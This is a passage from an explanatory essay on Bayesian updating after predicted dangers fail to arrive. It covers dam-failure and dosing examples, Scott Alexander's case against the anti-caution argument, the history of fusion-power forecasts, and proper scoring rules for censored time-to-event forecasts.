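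These figures assume that every carrier eventually falls ill. If a fifth of carriers never do, a healthy 70-year-old has a 20% chance of carrying the mutation instead of 6%, because good health is weaker evidence against it. But the chance of illness in the next ten years drops from 5.5% to about 4%. Since the two probabilities move in opposite directions, it matters whether "the risk is real" refers to the mutation or to the illness. De Vienne and de Vienne can't say how many carriers never fall ill. They left out 23 carriers without symptoms because some or all of them might still develop the disease. Cure models face the same difficulty with patients who haven't yet relapsed.

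### Dividing the blame between the danger and the date

So far each forecaster has had a single timing distribution, and the quiet years have counted as evidence only against the danger. But the owner may also be unsure about the timing. Suppose another engineer agrees that there is a 70% chance of a break but thinks that, if one happens, there is a 95% chance it will be in the first ten years. If the owner relies only on this forecast, ten quiet years reduce the chance of a break to 10%.

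Now suppose the owner can't choose between the two timing distributions and gives them equal weight. It helps to imagine 2,000 dams this time:

| Group of dams | At the start | Standing after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Will never break | 600 | 600 |
| Will break, with the broad timing (half within ten years) | 700 | 350 |
| Will break, with the narrow timing (95% within ten years) | 700 | 35 |
| Total | 2,000 | 985 |

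Of the 985 dams that remain, 385 will break, so belief in the danger falls from 70% to 39%. Of those 385, 350 have the broad timing, so the probability that a dam has the broad timing, if it is going to break, rises from 50% to 91%.

The missed date counts against both the danger and the narrow timing, by amounts that depend on how confident the date was. The odds that the danger is real fall to 27.5% of what they were, because that is the average share of the two timing distributions that still lies ahead. The odds between the distributions shift by a factor of ten toward the broader one, which has 50% of its probability left, compared with 5% for the narrow one. If the second engineer had put only 60% of the timing inside the first ten years, the ratio would have been 50% to 40%, and the owner would have had little more reason after the quiet decade to prefer one distribution to the other.

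The effect on the danger also depends on how strong the case for it was at the start:

| Share of the timing inside the ten years that have passed | New π if it was 10% | New π if it was 70% | New π if it was 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 68% | 99% |
| 50% | 5% | 54% | 98% |
| 72.5% (equal weight on the broad and narrow timings) | 3% | 39% | 96% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 10% | 83% |

When other evidence makes the danger almost certain, a missed date discredits the timing and little else. A doctor who gives a dying patient two months, and sees the patient alive after three, should revise the estimate of the time left without concluding that the patient will recover. But the 99% column applies only to people whose evidence for the danger doesn't depend on the calculation that produced the date. The engineer who had only the record of a leak, for example, can't use it.

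Falk and colleagues use a Sherlock Holmes story to show how much the starting confidence matters. Holmes deduces that a pearl is hidden in one of six plaster busts of Napoleon. Because he is certain, his confidence in each remaining bust grows as the others turn out empty, and he is sure of the last one. They cite a critic, D. E. H. Jones, who thought a scientist would have started by giving Holmes's theory about a 50% chance of being right. With that starting point, five empty busts leave only a one in seven chance that the pearl is in the sixth.

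### Trust in the person who warns

When one person warns repeatedly, listeners also have to decide how far to trust that person's estimates. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that people are often too quick to stop listening. He imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and then at 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

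Alexander gives a numerical example from the war in Ukraine. Some people feared that each new kind of weapon the United States sent might provoke Vladimir Putin into using a nuclear weapon. When several deliveries passed without a nuclear response, others declared the fear refuted. Alexander compares a theory that each new weapon has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear response with a theory that it has no chance. Suppose we begin by thinking the two equally likely. The chance of three deliveries passing without a nuclear response is 94% under the first theory and 100% under the second. After three such deliveries, our belief in the first theory should fall only from 50% to 48.5%.

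The result is very different for someone who claims a high chance each time:

| Chance of the event that the person gives for each round | Trust at the start | Trust after three quiet rounds | Trust after ten quiet rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 48.5% | 45% |
| 10% | 50% | 42% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 50% | 0.1% | Practically zero |

Trust here means the probability that the person's estimate is right, assuming the only alternative is that there is no danger. The calculation is the same as for the dam, with the person's estimate in place of the fault.

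Using the table requires a probability, but people who issue warnings seldom give one. "This might be the one that does it" could mean a 2% chance or a 40% chance. A critic who counts three such warnings as three failed predictions is in effect reading "might" as "will". Anyone who warns regularly can avoid this misreading by stating a probability each time.

A low estimate is almost impossible to test. It would take 114 quiet rounds to bring the odds against the 2% theory to ten to one. This protects someone who made up the figure as much as someone who had good grounds for it. Three quiet rounds should make us trust both of them slightly less, and our reasons for trusting either have to come from other evidence.

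When a person loses our trust, our estimate should return to what it would have been without that person, not drop to zero. If a pundit announces that the ageing Fidel Castro is about to die, and he doesn't, Alexander advises going back to the actuarial table, which gives the death rate for men of Castro's age. He also puts an old man's chance of developing dementia at about 4% a year. Someone who last looked into an elderly politician's health two years ago should therefore assume about an 8% chance that dementia has begun since, however many false reports there have been.

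### Does the danger have to grow?

Alexander limits his argument to dangers that become more likely with time or dose and that must arrive eventually. His examples include old age, toxic drugs, military provocation and advances in AI. His counterexample is Penny Panic, an invented character who warns before every election that if the Republicans win, they will cancel future elections and rule as dictators. They win several times and do neither. He argues that the risk of dictatorship doesn't rise with each election until it becomes certain, so listeners should start with some fixed chance per term and change it only if they get new evidence.

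Penny's estimates count as evidence to the extent we trust her. Suppose she puts the chance of a dictatorship at 90% per term, we put it at practically nothing, and we think she is as likely to be right as we are. Our combined estimate for the next term is 45%. After three terms without a dictatorship, it should fall to 0.09%. If she had said 2%, those three terms would give us hardly any reason to trust her less.

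This arithmetic holds even if the danger stays constant. Alexander's calculation about Ukraine uses the same 2% for every delivery. Such a danger can also justify repeated warnings, since a 2% chance in each round means a more than 50% chance of the event happening at least once in 35 rounds. A person who gave such a warning 20 times and saw nothing happen may have been right about the risk every time.

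Growth in the dose changes how much we can infer about the next round from the rounds that passed without harm. Suppose the drug has a fatal dose that is equally likely to lie anywhere up to 1,000 mg. The first dose of 100 mg then has a 10% chance of killing the patient. For a patient who has survived every earlier dose, the chance is 17% at 250 mg, 33% at 500 mg and 100% at 1,000 mg. Each time the patient survives, the doctor has more reason to warn about the next dose.

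With a constant danger, the reverse is true. Our alarm should fade as quiet rounds pass, as the absent-minded professor's hopes do, because each quiet round is fair evidence about the next. If Penny had said 10% per term, our combined estimate would start at 5%, fall to 4.2% after three quiet terms and reach 2.6% after ten.

So a great deal depends on whether the danger really grows, which Alexander's condition doesn't establish. Penny could say that each term in office weakens the courts and the press, making the next term more dangerous than the last. Her warnings would then have the same form as the doctor's. But we know from other evidence that every substance, even water, is toxic at a high enough dose, while Penny would still have to show that the courts are getting weaker.

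His other condition, that the event must happen eventually, can also be true without being very informative. He points out that some level of provocation, such as a nuclear attack on Moscow, would obviously start a world war. But governments may never come near that level, in which case the probability of such a war over any period we care about could be small.

Alexander recommends starting with a curve that shows how the danger rises, and treating each warning as a reminder of it. The shape of that curve determines how much each round without harm should lower our estimate of the danger. Suppose we think there is a 70% chance that the drug is fatal at some dose the patient might take. If the patient survives 500 mg, our estimate falls to 69% if we had assigned only 5% of that probability to doses up to 500 mg, but to 10% if we had assigned 95% of it to them.

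## Why forecast dates keep moving

A forecaster who learns only that an event hasn't happened yet usually has to move the median date later, even if the original forecast was perfect. How fast the date should move depends on how the forecast spreads probability over time. People complain that fusion power is always 20 or 30 years away, and some say the same of artificial intelligence, but a receding date doesn't prove that the forecaster was wrong all along.

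### How fast a median date should recede

Consider three forecasts of an event that is certain to happen eventually, so that only its timing is in doubt.

One forecaster believes the hazard rate is a constant 5% a year, acting continuously. The chance that the event hasn't happened after t years is e^(−0.05t), which falls to one half at 13.9 years. Radioactive atoms behave the same way because they don't age, so an atom that has survived a century is no closer to decaying than a new one. After ten years without the event, the median is still 13.9 years away. The median date therefore moves one year later each year, and the forecaster could correctly say "about 14 years away" for a lifetime.

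A forecaster believes that an event will come within 20 years and that every year is equally likely, so the median forecast is year 10. If the event hasn't happened after ten years, the remaining ten are still equally likely, and the median is now year 15. The median moves later by only half a year for each year that passes, so the expected wait keeps shrinking.

A more ignorant forecaster doesn't know the hazard rate and spreads belief over many possible rates, using a gamma distribution with shape 1 and a scale of 0.1 per year. The average rate is then 10% a year, and the chance that the event hasn't happened after t years is 10/(10 + t), so the median is again year 10. But each year without the event is evidence that the true rate is low. After s such years, the same formula holds with 10 + s in place of 10 and t counted from the present. The median is then 10 + s years away, so the median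 date moves two years later for each year that passes without the event.

| Forecast | Median date at the start | After 5 quiet years | After 10 quiet years | After 15 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard of 5% a year | Year 13.9 | Year 18.9 | Year 23.9 | Year 28.9 |
| Evenly spread within 20 years | Year 10 | Year 12.5 | Year 15 | Year 17.5 |
| Unknown hazard rate | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 40 |

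After a quiet decade, the forecaster who doesn't know the hazard rate should therefore move the forecast from year 10 to year 30. The forecaster with a deadline could do so only by abandoning the original forecast, which ruled out year 30.

If the event may never happen, a forecast can also stop having a median date. The engineer's median for the dam breaking moves from year 14 to year 19 after ten years without a break. After 12 such years there is no median, because the chance that the dam will ever break has fallen below one half.

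Critics also see a biased sample, because people stop arguing about the dates of dangers that have already struck. If 1,000 dangers each had a constant hazard rate of 5% a year, about 393 would strike in the first ten years. For each of the other 607, the median forecast date would then be ten years later than it was at the start. Anyone who looked only at those 607 would see that all the dates had slipped, even though the forecasts were right.

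This defence gets weaker with time. Suppose someone has said "20 years away" for 60 years, meaning a constant hazard with an even chance of the event in any 20-year stretch. The chance of three such stretches in a row passing without the event is one in eight. That isn't low enough to refute the forecast, but it is a good reason to take a longer estimate more seriously.

### What a sound forecaster cannot expect

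Although a forecaster can expect the median date to move, the probability of the event by a fixed date must not be expected to rise or fall on average. With the constant 5% hazard, the chance of the event by year 20 is 63% at the start. By year 10 there is a 39% chance that it has happened, in which case the probability becomes 100%. There is a 61% chance that it hasn't. Then only ten years remain, and the probability of the event by year 20 is 39%. The average over both possible pasts is the figure the forecaster started with:

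0.39 × 100% + 0.61 × 39% = 63%

If the probability-weighted average of a forecaster's possible future figures differed from today's figure, the forecaster would already have a reason to change it. Someone who planned to keep saying 63% throughout a quiet decade would have an average of 78%, which contradicts the initial 63%. Under the updating formula, the probability must fall in quiet years because it would have jumped to 100% if the event had happened.

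Statisticians call a quantity with this property a martingale. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the idea to the beliefs of language models, describes it as being unable to predict the direction of one's next revision. Strictly, the rule is that the expected change is zero. There is a 95% chance that nothing will happen in the coming year and the probability will fall from 63% to 61%, so a bet on a downward revision would usually win. The 5% chance of a rise to 100% offsets this likely but small fall.

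The rule does require forecasters to make a change as soon as they can foresee it. If the engineer expects next year's survey to raise the estimate for the dam, the engineer should raise it now. The same applies to a project manager who has postponed the opening every spring for ten years and privately expects to do so again.

Checking a forecaster against this rule requires fixed dates. Under a constant hazard, a forecaster can correctly repeat "a 63% chance within the next 20 years" every year, because the 20 years start again each time. But if the forecast is "a 63% chance by 2046", the probability should fall after a decade without the event, unless other news has made the event more likely.

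### Testing how much a belief moves

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) turned the rule into a test that requires only a series of stated probabilities. The tester doesn't need to know what news the forecaster received or how to interpret it.

The test compares movement with the fall in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the current probability, so it is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, movement must on average equal the fall in uncertainty, so a forecaster who often makes large revisions should also be learning a lot.

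Their example is a bet that two fair coins will both land heads. The probability starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero, and the movement is 0.25², or 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50%, which also adds 1/16, and the second coin then moves it to zero or 100%, which adds 0.5², or 1/4, for a total of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, equal to the uncertainty that the two tosses remove.

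In a 2019 working version of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin also calculate how much movement is suspicious in a single series. A sound forecaster who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.69. A pundit who started at 50% and then swung between 30% and 70% would exceed that limit after about 17 swings. A single series can't fail the test by moving too little, because the forecaster may have received no news.

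Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who gave 593,218 probabilities for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the volunteers' beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Volunteers whose beliefs moved too much in the first half of a year tended to show the same pattern in the second. Random error in the probabilities adds movement, but Augenblick and Rabin calculated that it would have to be implausibly large to explain the result. The organisers paid the volunteers for taking part, not for accuracy, so people with more at stake might do better. Prices on Betfair, a betting exchange, moved only about 5% too much during sports matches, and about 1% too much when the smallest trades were excluded. An algorithm's estimates of the chance of winning a baseball game moved 7% too little.

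People may revise their forecasts too much partly because the evidence they receive is often weak. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. A single quiet year is usually weak evidence about a slow danger.

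The test is poor at detecting the fault behind the "always 20 years away" complaint. It detects beliefs that drift back towards 50% too often, or not often enough, while the complaint is about beliefs that keep moving one way. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who updated correctly but started at 60% instead of the correct 50%. With 100 series of beliefs, their test detected the error 6% of the time, hardly more than its rate of false positives. Checking whether the average change was zero detected it 52% of the time. That check is better for a forecaster whose dates always seem to start too early, provided it includes the events that did happen.

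### The record on fusion power

Physicists have been trying since the 1950s to generate electricity from fusion, the process that powers the sun. Popik's *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be* lists printed versions of the joke in its title. The earliest is from 1990, when the physicist Robert Park added that fusion now seemed to be 60 years away. Fumento (2017), in *State of the Union*, wrote that proponents had been saying for 60 years that fusion was 30 years away.

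Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, recalls a different pattern from 60 years in the field. After ten years of research, the reactor was forecast to be ten years away; after 20 years it was 20 years away, and after 30 it was 30. Someone who began using the forecast with an unknown hazard rate in the tenth year would have made the same predictions.

Records of old forecasts are more reliable than people's memories of them. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would find a way to control fusion "within the next two decades" (Jacquinot 2009, *Fusion history beyond the fiascos*). Time's *The Atomic Future* reported that he considered this estimate conservative. According to an anecdote in Modern Power Systems, when someone asked him at a 1958 conference how long it would take now, he kept to his original date and replied "Twenty minus two". At the same conference,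 the American physicist Edward Teller warned that fusion might not be economic before the end of the century.

Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* reprints David Rose's 1968 forecast that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might take another 20 to 30 to reach the grid. American planners then set targets in 1976, 1990 and 1995. Long Now's *A Fusion Breakthrough* recalls that in 2010 Ed Moses, director of the National Ignition Facility, a large laser laboratory, said its technology could produce "clean fusion power this decade". In 2018 Robert Mumgaard, head of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, gave a figure of 15 years in a Guardian interview quoted in Fabius Maximus' *The bright light of fusion might burn away climate doomsters' fears* (2018).

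| Year | Forecaster | Event | Date given | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Bhabha | Controlled fusion energy | By 1975 | 20 |
| 1958 | Teller | Economic fusion power | Perhaps not before 2000 | 42 or more |
| 1968 | Rose | Fusion power on the grid | 1993 to 2003 | 25 to 35 |
| 1976 | US energy agency | Demonstration reactor | About 1990 to the early 21st century, depending on funds | 14 to 25 or more |
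| 1990 | US advisory panel | Demonstration plant | 2025 | 35 |
| 1995 | US presidential panel | Commercial plants | About 2040 | 45 |
| 2010 | Moses | Clean fusion power | By 2020 | 10 |
| 2018 | Mumgaard | Fusion power on the grid | 2033 | 15 |

Thirty years is a fair average for the forecasts from 1968 to 1995, but too long for Bhabha's and for those since 2010. The forecasts came from different groups, gave different numbers, and concerned different events. A demonstration plant, for example, should come well before a commercial one. The recent short forecasts came from people running laboratories and companies, while several of the longer ones came from advisory panels.

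Surveys of fusion companies show how a target can differ from a forecast. In the Fusion Industry Association's *The global fusion industry in 2025* (2025), 28 of the 41 companies that gave a date for first supplying power to the grid themselves chose 2030 to 2035. But World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report* reports that only 53% of the 45 companies that answered a question about the whole industry expected any plant to deliver electricity by 2035. Different companies skipped different questions, but many seem to have given a target for themselves and a more honest forecast for the industry.

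The share of companies that expect fusion power on the grid by the end of the 2030s may be falling. It was 88% in the 2023 survey (Fusion Industry Association, 2024) and 84% in 2025. Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) reports 71% in the latest survey but describes this as growing confidence, because "over two-thirds" chose the 2030s in 2021. The companies and the wording changed between surveys, so neither trend is certain.

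Forecasters can also keep a date by changing the event they predict. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that the American company Helion once expected its prototype to demonstrate net electricity, meaning more than it consumes, as soon as 2024. Its stated goal is now only to demonstrate electricity from fusion. Helion says the term "net electricity" caused confusion. The company also removed a prediction that its first power plant would produce electricity by 2028. On its website, it now promises "initial operations" that year without defining them, and an executive has ruled out full power in 2028. Someone who compared only the years on the website would think the plant was on schedule.

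### Did the money fail to come?

Defenders of the early forecasts argue that the dates assumed funding that never came. The best evidence for this is the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), which gave dates for five levels of effort. With the maximum effort, a demonstration reactor might operate around 1990. An "aggressive" programme would aim for 1998, and slower growth in funds might delay the reactor until the early 21st century. At the lowest level, a practical system "might never be built". Less money would therefore make fusion power less likely as well as later.

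In *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004), Stephen Dean, who chaired the committee behind the plan, compared the proposed budgets with the actual ones. Congress passed a law in 1980 calling for a demonstration plant around the end of the century, he writes, but the government never carried it out. The 1990 panel assumed that the yearly budget would rise from $318 million to $620 million by 1996, but it was $244 million that year. The 1995 panel had also called its dates reasonable only if the necessary funds were available, according to the American Institute of Physics.

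This is a good defence of the 1976 planners, because they stated the condition in advance. It doesn't defend Bhabha, who gave a date without a condition. It only partly excuses Moses, because the government had built his laser facility, though a power plant would have needed much more money. Herman wrote in *Fusion* (1990) that the scientists had never blamed a lack of government funds for their failure to develop a reactor. She was writing before the deepest cuts of the 1990s, but her account suggests that some of the delay was technical.

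A date that depends on funding also leaves out how likely the funding is. Suppose the planners gave a reactor by 2000 an 80% chance with the money and a 5% chance without it, and put the chance of getting the money at 25%. Their overall probability would have been about 24%. A politician deciding on the budget needs the 80% and the 5%, while an electricity company deciding whether to build coal plants needs the 24%. When the money didn't come, the 80% estimate went untested, so we can't use it to judge whether the planners understood the physics.

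### What to ask when a forecast changes

A forecaster who announces a new median should also give the whole distribution, including the probability that the event happens by each of several fixed dates and the probability that it never happens. Two forecasters who both give year 10 as their median may have to move to year 15 and year 30 if a decade passes without the event, because the rest of their distributions differ. It also helps to ask forecasters at the start what they will predict if nothing happens for five years, because their answer commits them to how much later the date will move.

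The forecaster should also give a reason for each change. Years without the event account for part of it, and anyone with the original distribution can calculate how much. If a forecaster who assumes a constant 5% annual hazard moves the median from year 13.9 to year 40 after ten years without the event, those years explain only ten years of the shift. The other 16 need another reason, such as a failed experiment, a smaller budget or a new definition of the event. A new date alone also doesn't show whether the forecaster has become less sure that the event will happen at all. Neuhauser cites two physicists whose papers question whether Helion's approach can work. If they are right, moving the date to 2030 would be the wrong correction. Helion disputes their criticisms.

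Finally, once we remove the effect of quiet years, revisions should go in both directions, because experiments sometimes go better than expected and budgets sometimes grow. If ten independent pieces of news were each as likely to bring the date forward as to push it back, the chance of all ten moving it the same way would be one in 512. If all ten pushed it back, the forecaster was probably too optimistic at the start and has been correcting the mistake a little at a time.

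## How forecasts of timing are scored

We can score a forecast of timing even if the event has not happened, as long as the forecaster gave a probability for each period and for "later or never". Here are three forecasts for the engineer's dam, from A, who expects it to break soon, B, the engineer, and C, a sceptic.

| Forecaster | Each of years 1 to 5 | Each of years 6 to 20 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
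| A | 16% | 1% | 5% |
| B | 3.5% | 3.5% | 30% |
| C | 0.25% | 0.25% | 95% |

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so a perfect score is zero. If the dam breaks in year 12, we use the probability of a break in year 12. If it is still standing when we look, the case is censored, and we use all the probability that the forecaster left for later or never. After ten years without a break, A has 1% left for each of the next ten years and 5% beyond them, or 15% in total, and the logarithm of 0.15 is −1.90.

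| What has happened | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still standing after 10 years | −1.90 | −0.43 | −0.03 |
| Broke in year 3 | −1.83 | −3.35 | −5.99 |
| Broke in year 12 | −4.61 | −3.35 | −5.99 |
| Still standing after 20 years | −3.00 | −1.20 | −0.05 |

After ten quiet years, C, the sceptic, is in first place, 0.41 points ahead of B, having given a high probability that each year would pass without a break. If the dam then breaks in year 12, C falls to last place, because C gave a break that year a probability of only 0.25% and so loses far more than the earlier lead.

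The logarithm encourages forecasters to report the probability they believe. If the score were simply the probability given to the actual outcome, someone who believed that a break had a 70% chance would expect 0.58 for saying so (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but 0.70 for claiming to be certain of a break. With the logarithm, claiming certainty risks a score of minus infinity, and saying 70% gives the best expected score. A scoring rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. An adviser who had said "within ten years or never" would score minus infinity if the dam broke in year 12, because the forecast had ruled that out.

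Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, show that a scoring rule that isn't proper can rank a worse forecaster above a better one. They simulated 10,000 products, each of which fails after three stages of random length. One forecaster knows how long the first two stages will last and has the right probabilities for the third. A pessimist has the same information but expects the third stage to be, on average, half as long as it really is. The logarithmic score correctly ranks the first forecaster higher, but using the plain probability as the score ranks the pessimist higher.

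### Separate marks for whether and when

Once the dam has broken, we can divide the logarithmic score between the two claims in a warning. The probability that a forecaster gave to year 12 is π multiplied by the share of the timing distribution that falls in year 12, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If π is the chance of a break within 20 years, the scores for a break in year 12 divide like this:

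| Forecaster | Score for whether | Score for when | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.05 | −4.55 | −4.61 |
| B | −0.36 | −3.00 | −3.35 |
| C | −3.00 | −3.00 | −5.99 |

A was nearly certain that the dam would break, and almost all the points A lost were for the date. B and C spread their probabilities over the possible dates in the same way, so their scores differ only because C doubted that the dam would break at all.

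We can't do this while the dam is standing. The score is then the logarithm of 1 − πF(t), and a forecaster can score well either by doubting the danger or by expecting it late. As with the two doctors' forecasts of relapses, we can't tell from the early years alone which of these the forecaster did.

### What one dam can show

The difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores measures how strongly the outcome favours one over the other. C gave a 97.5% chance of ten quiet years and B gave 65%, so the ten quiet years favour C by 1.5 to 1. If we trusted them equally at the start, we should now put 60% on C and 40% on B. A break in year 12 would favour B by 14 to 1, because B gave that year 3.5% and C gave it 0.25%. That is strong evidence, but someone with good independent grounds for being 99% sure of C at the start should still be 88% sure after such a break.

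A good forecaster can also lose by bad luck. Even if B's probabilities are exactly right, there is a 65% chance that C leads after ten years and a 30% chance that C leads after 20. The chance that C has the better total after ten years drops to 9% with ten such dams and to 1% with 20. These figures assume that the dams break independently. If they all stand on the same fault, one earthquake could break several, and 20 dams would provide much less evidence than 20 independent ones. We also can't tell from one dam whether B is well calibrated, because calibration is about how often events happen across many forecasts.

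What prompts us to score a forecast also matters. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that if we judge forecasters only after an extreme event, they have a reason to exaggerate its probability, because nobody scores them when no such event happens. Journalists do something similar when they look for the economist who predicted the crash. If we scored the dam's forecasters only if it broke, B would do better to move the 30% for "never" into the 20 years, because probability placed on "never" could not improve B's score.

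### Credit for being close

A gave year 6 and year 20 a 1% chance each, so A's logarithmic score is −4.61 if the dam breaks in either year, even though year 6 is much closer to what A expected. Statisticians call the score "local" because it depends only on the probability given to the observed event, as *A Proper Scoring Rule for Validation of Competing Risks Models* (2021) explains.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, does give credit for being close. For each year, take the probability that the forecaster gave to a break by the end of that year. Subtract 1 if the dam has broken by then, or 0 if it hasn't. Square the difference, and add up the squares for all the years:

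CRPS = sum over years of (stated chance of a break by that year − outcome by that year)²

With continuous time, the sum becomes an integral. Each squared difference is a Brier score, the usual score for a yes-or-no forecast, so the CRPS treats a forecast of timing as a series of yes-or-no forecasts, one for each possible deadline. The CRPS is in years, and lower is better. If a forecaster names one date with certainty, the CRPS is the number of years between that date and the event.

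| What has happened | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still standing after 10 years | 4.85 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Broke in year 6 | 1.65 | 4.87 | 14.04 |
| Broke in year 12 | 5.67 | 2.44 | 8.30 |
| Broke in year 20 | 12.15 | 3.12 | 0.92 |

The last three rows count all 20 years. A now does far better if the dam breaks in year 6 than in year 20. For a break in year 20, the logarithmic score puts C last, while the CRPS puts C first because C was right about 19 of the 20 deadlines. Both rules are proper, so over many dams both would favour a forecaster with the right probabilities. But they can rank forecasters differently on a single outcome, and they can differ on which of two mistaken forecasters is worse. Neither score depends on how many people live in the valley.

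The sum has to stop at some date. B gives a 30% chance that the dam never breaks, so if it did break, B would be wrong by 30 percentage points about every later deadline, and the total would grow forever. Taggart and colleagues recommend stopping at the same fixed date for every forecaster and every case. The score remains proper up to that date, even if the event may never happen.

The stopping date can affect the ranking of imperfect forecasters. In the simulation, an optimist knows the first two stages but expects the third to last three times as long as it should. When scoring stops at six months, the optimist beats a forecaster who knows only the first stage but has the right probabilities for the other two. When it stops at 12 months, the order reverses. The forecaster with the most information and the right probabilities comes first both times.

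### Scores while events are outstanding

Some obvious ways of dealing with unfinished cases give misleading scores, such as scoring only the events that have happened. Four months into their simulation, when 21% of the products had failed, Taggart and colleagues scored just those failures with the CRPS. The pessimist scored better than the forecaster with the right probabilities, because counting only early failures favors forecasts of early failure.

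The flaw in another rule took longer to find. *Countdown Regression* (2018) adapted the CRPS to censored cases and claimed that the result, the survival-CRPS, was proper. Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021) proved that it isn't in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*. If the event happens before the cut-off, the rule counts errors for every deadline, including those after the cut-off. If the event hasn't happened by the cut-off, the rule counts errors only for deadlines up to that point. With a fixed cut-off, forecasters can therefore improve their expected score by taking all the probability they give to later dates and placing it just after the cut-off, whatever they believe.

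The logarithmic score with censored cases, as used for the dam, passed Rindt and colleagues' test. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, give a general method that explains why. If we stop watching the dam after year 10, we can record only 11 outcomes: a break in one of the ten years, or "still standing". The method reduces the forecast to the same 11 outcomes before scoring it. This also works for the CRPS and the Brier score. The method averages over the possible cut-offs when cases leave the study at different times and we don't know how long we would have watched a case that ended early.

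The average has to be based on how long observers actually watch rather than on the forecaster's beliefs about the event. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) extended four scoring rules to censored data and proved them proper under certain conditions. But some of these rules need weights that depend on the true timing distribution, which nobody knows. The weights can be taken from the forecast being scored instead, but in simulations Jonkers and colleagues found that this could rank the correct forecast last of five. Their own scores ranked it first under all four censoring patterns they tried.

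*When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues, 2022) argues that even the standard Brier score for survival data can reward forecasters for understating the chance of survival if some cases would still be free of the event at the end of the study. The score's formula leaves those cases out of the average. If 650 of 1,000 dams are standing after ten years and the formula omits 100 of the 650, a forecaster gets the best score by giving a dam a 61% chance of standing (550 out of 900), although 65% is correct. The logarithmic score can in theory fail in a similar way, but it performed well in the paper's simulations. The paper recommends at least 50 to 100 cases for a reliable comparison, far more than anyone has for most of the dangers people argue about.

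All these methods also assume that the reason we stop watching has nothing to do with how close the event is. With warnings, that is often false. If owners repair a dam as soon as they see cracks, the most dangerous dams leave the record just before they would have broken. If we treat each repair as an ordinary censored case, we underestimate how dangerous the original dams were, and the repairs wrongly count in the sceptic's favour. Jonkers and colleagues warn that the data alone generally can't show how large this distortion is.

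Taggart and colleagues prove that no rule can properly score a forecast of the average waiting time if observation stops at a fixed date. Two forecasters can agree about every year up to that date and still have different averages, because they disagree about what comes later. Median dates and other percentiles, such as the date by which a forecaster sees a 10% chance of the event, don't have this problem, so they are more practical to ask for.

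### Why early events crowd the record

Many forecasting questions ask whether something will happen by a deadline. These questions can resolve "yes" at any time, but they can't resolve "no" until the deadline. Until then, the record of resolved questions includes events that came early and omits those that are late or will never come. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, shows how this misleads people who check forecasts. Elections and other scheduled events don't cause the problem, because the question resolves on the same day whether the answer is "yes" or "no".

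In the earlier example, each of the 1,000 dams has a 70% chance of breaking within 20 years. After ten years, 350 have broken and the other 650 questions are still open. A researcher who counts only the resolved questions finds that all 350 dams broke, and wrongly concludes that 70% was much too low.

Lehmann first simulated 100,000 independent events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. The events had bell-shaped timing distributions and random deadlines. Lehmann checked the forecasts at ten points, from a tenth of the way through the period to the end. At the first nine, events seemed to happen more often than the forecaster had predicted. The forecasts matched the outcomes only at the last point, when every deadline had passed.

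Lehmann then looked for the same effect on Metaculus, a website where people make forecasts and build up a track record. The data covered all 2,018 yes-or-no questions whose answers were known in August 2024, with 435,259 forecasts from 12,795 people. For 35 of the questions (1.7%), the deadline was still in the future. One, for example, asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021. Including those 35 questions raised the frequency of "yes" outcomes, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. The frequency could only rise, because all 35 events had happened, but the increase is surprisingly large for so few questions. The error could be much larger in a collection with more long deadlines.

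The remedy is to leave out every question whose deadline falls after the day the data were collected, even if the answer is known. Metaculus already corrects for the bias in its published record. Sorting forecasts by how long the event took to happen doesn't work, though it is a more natural idea. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) warns that a group of events that happened within a year will include many that came sooner than anyone could reasonably have expected.

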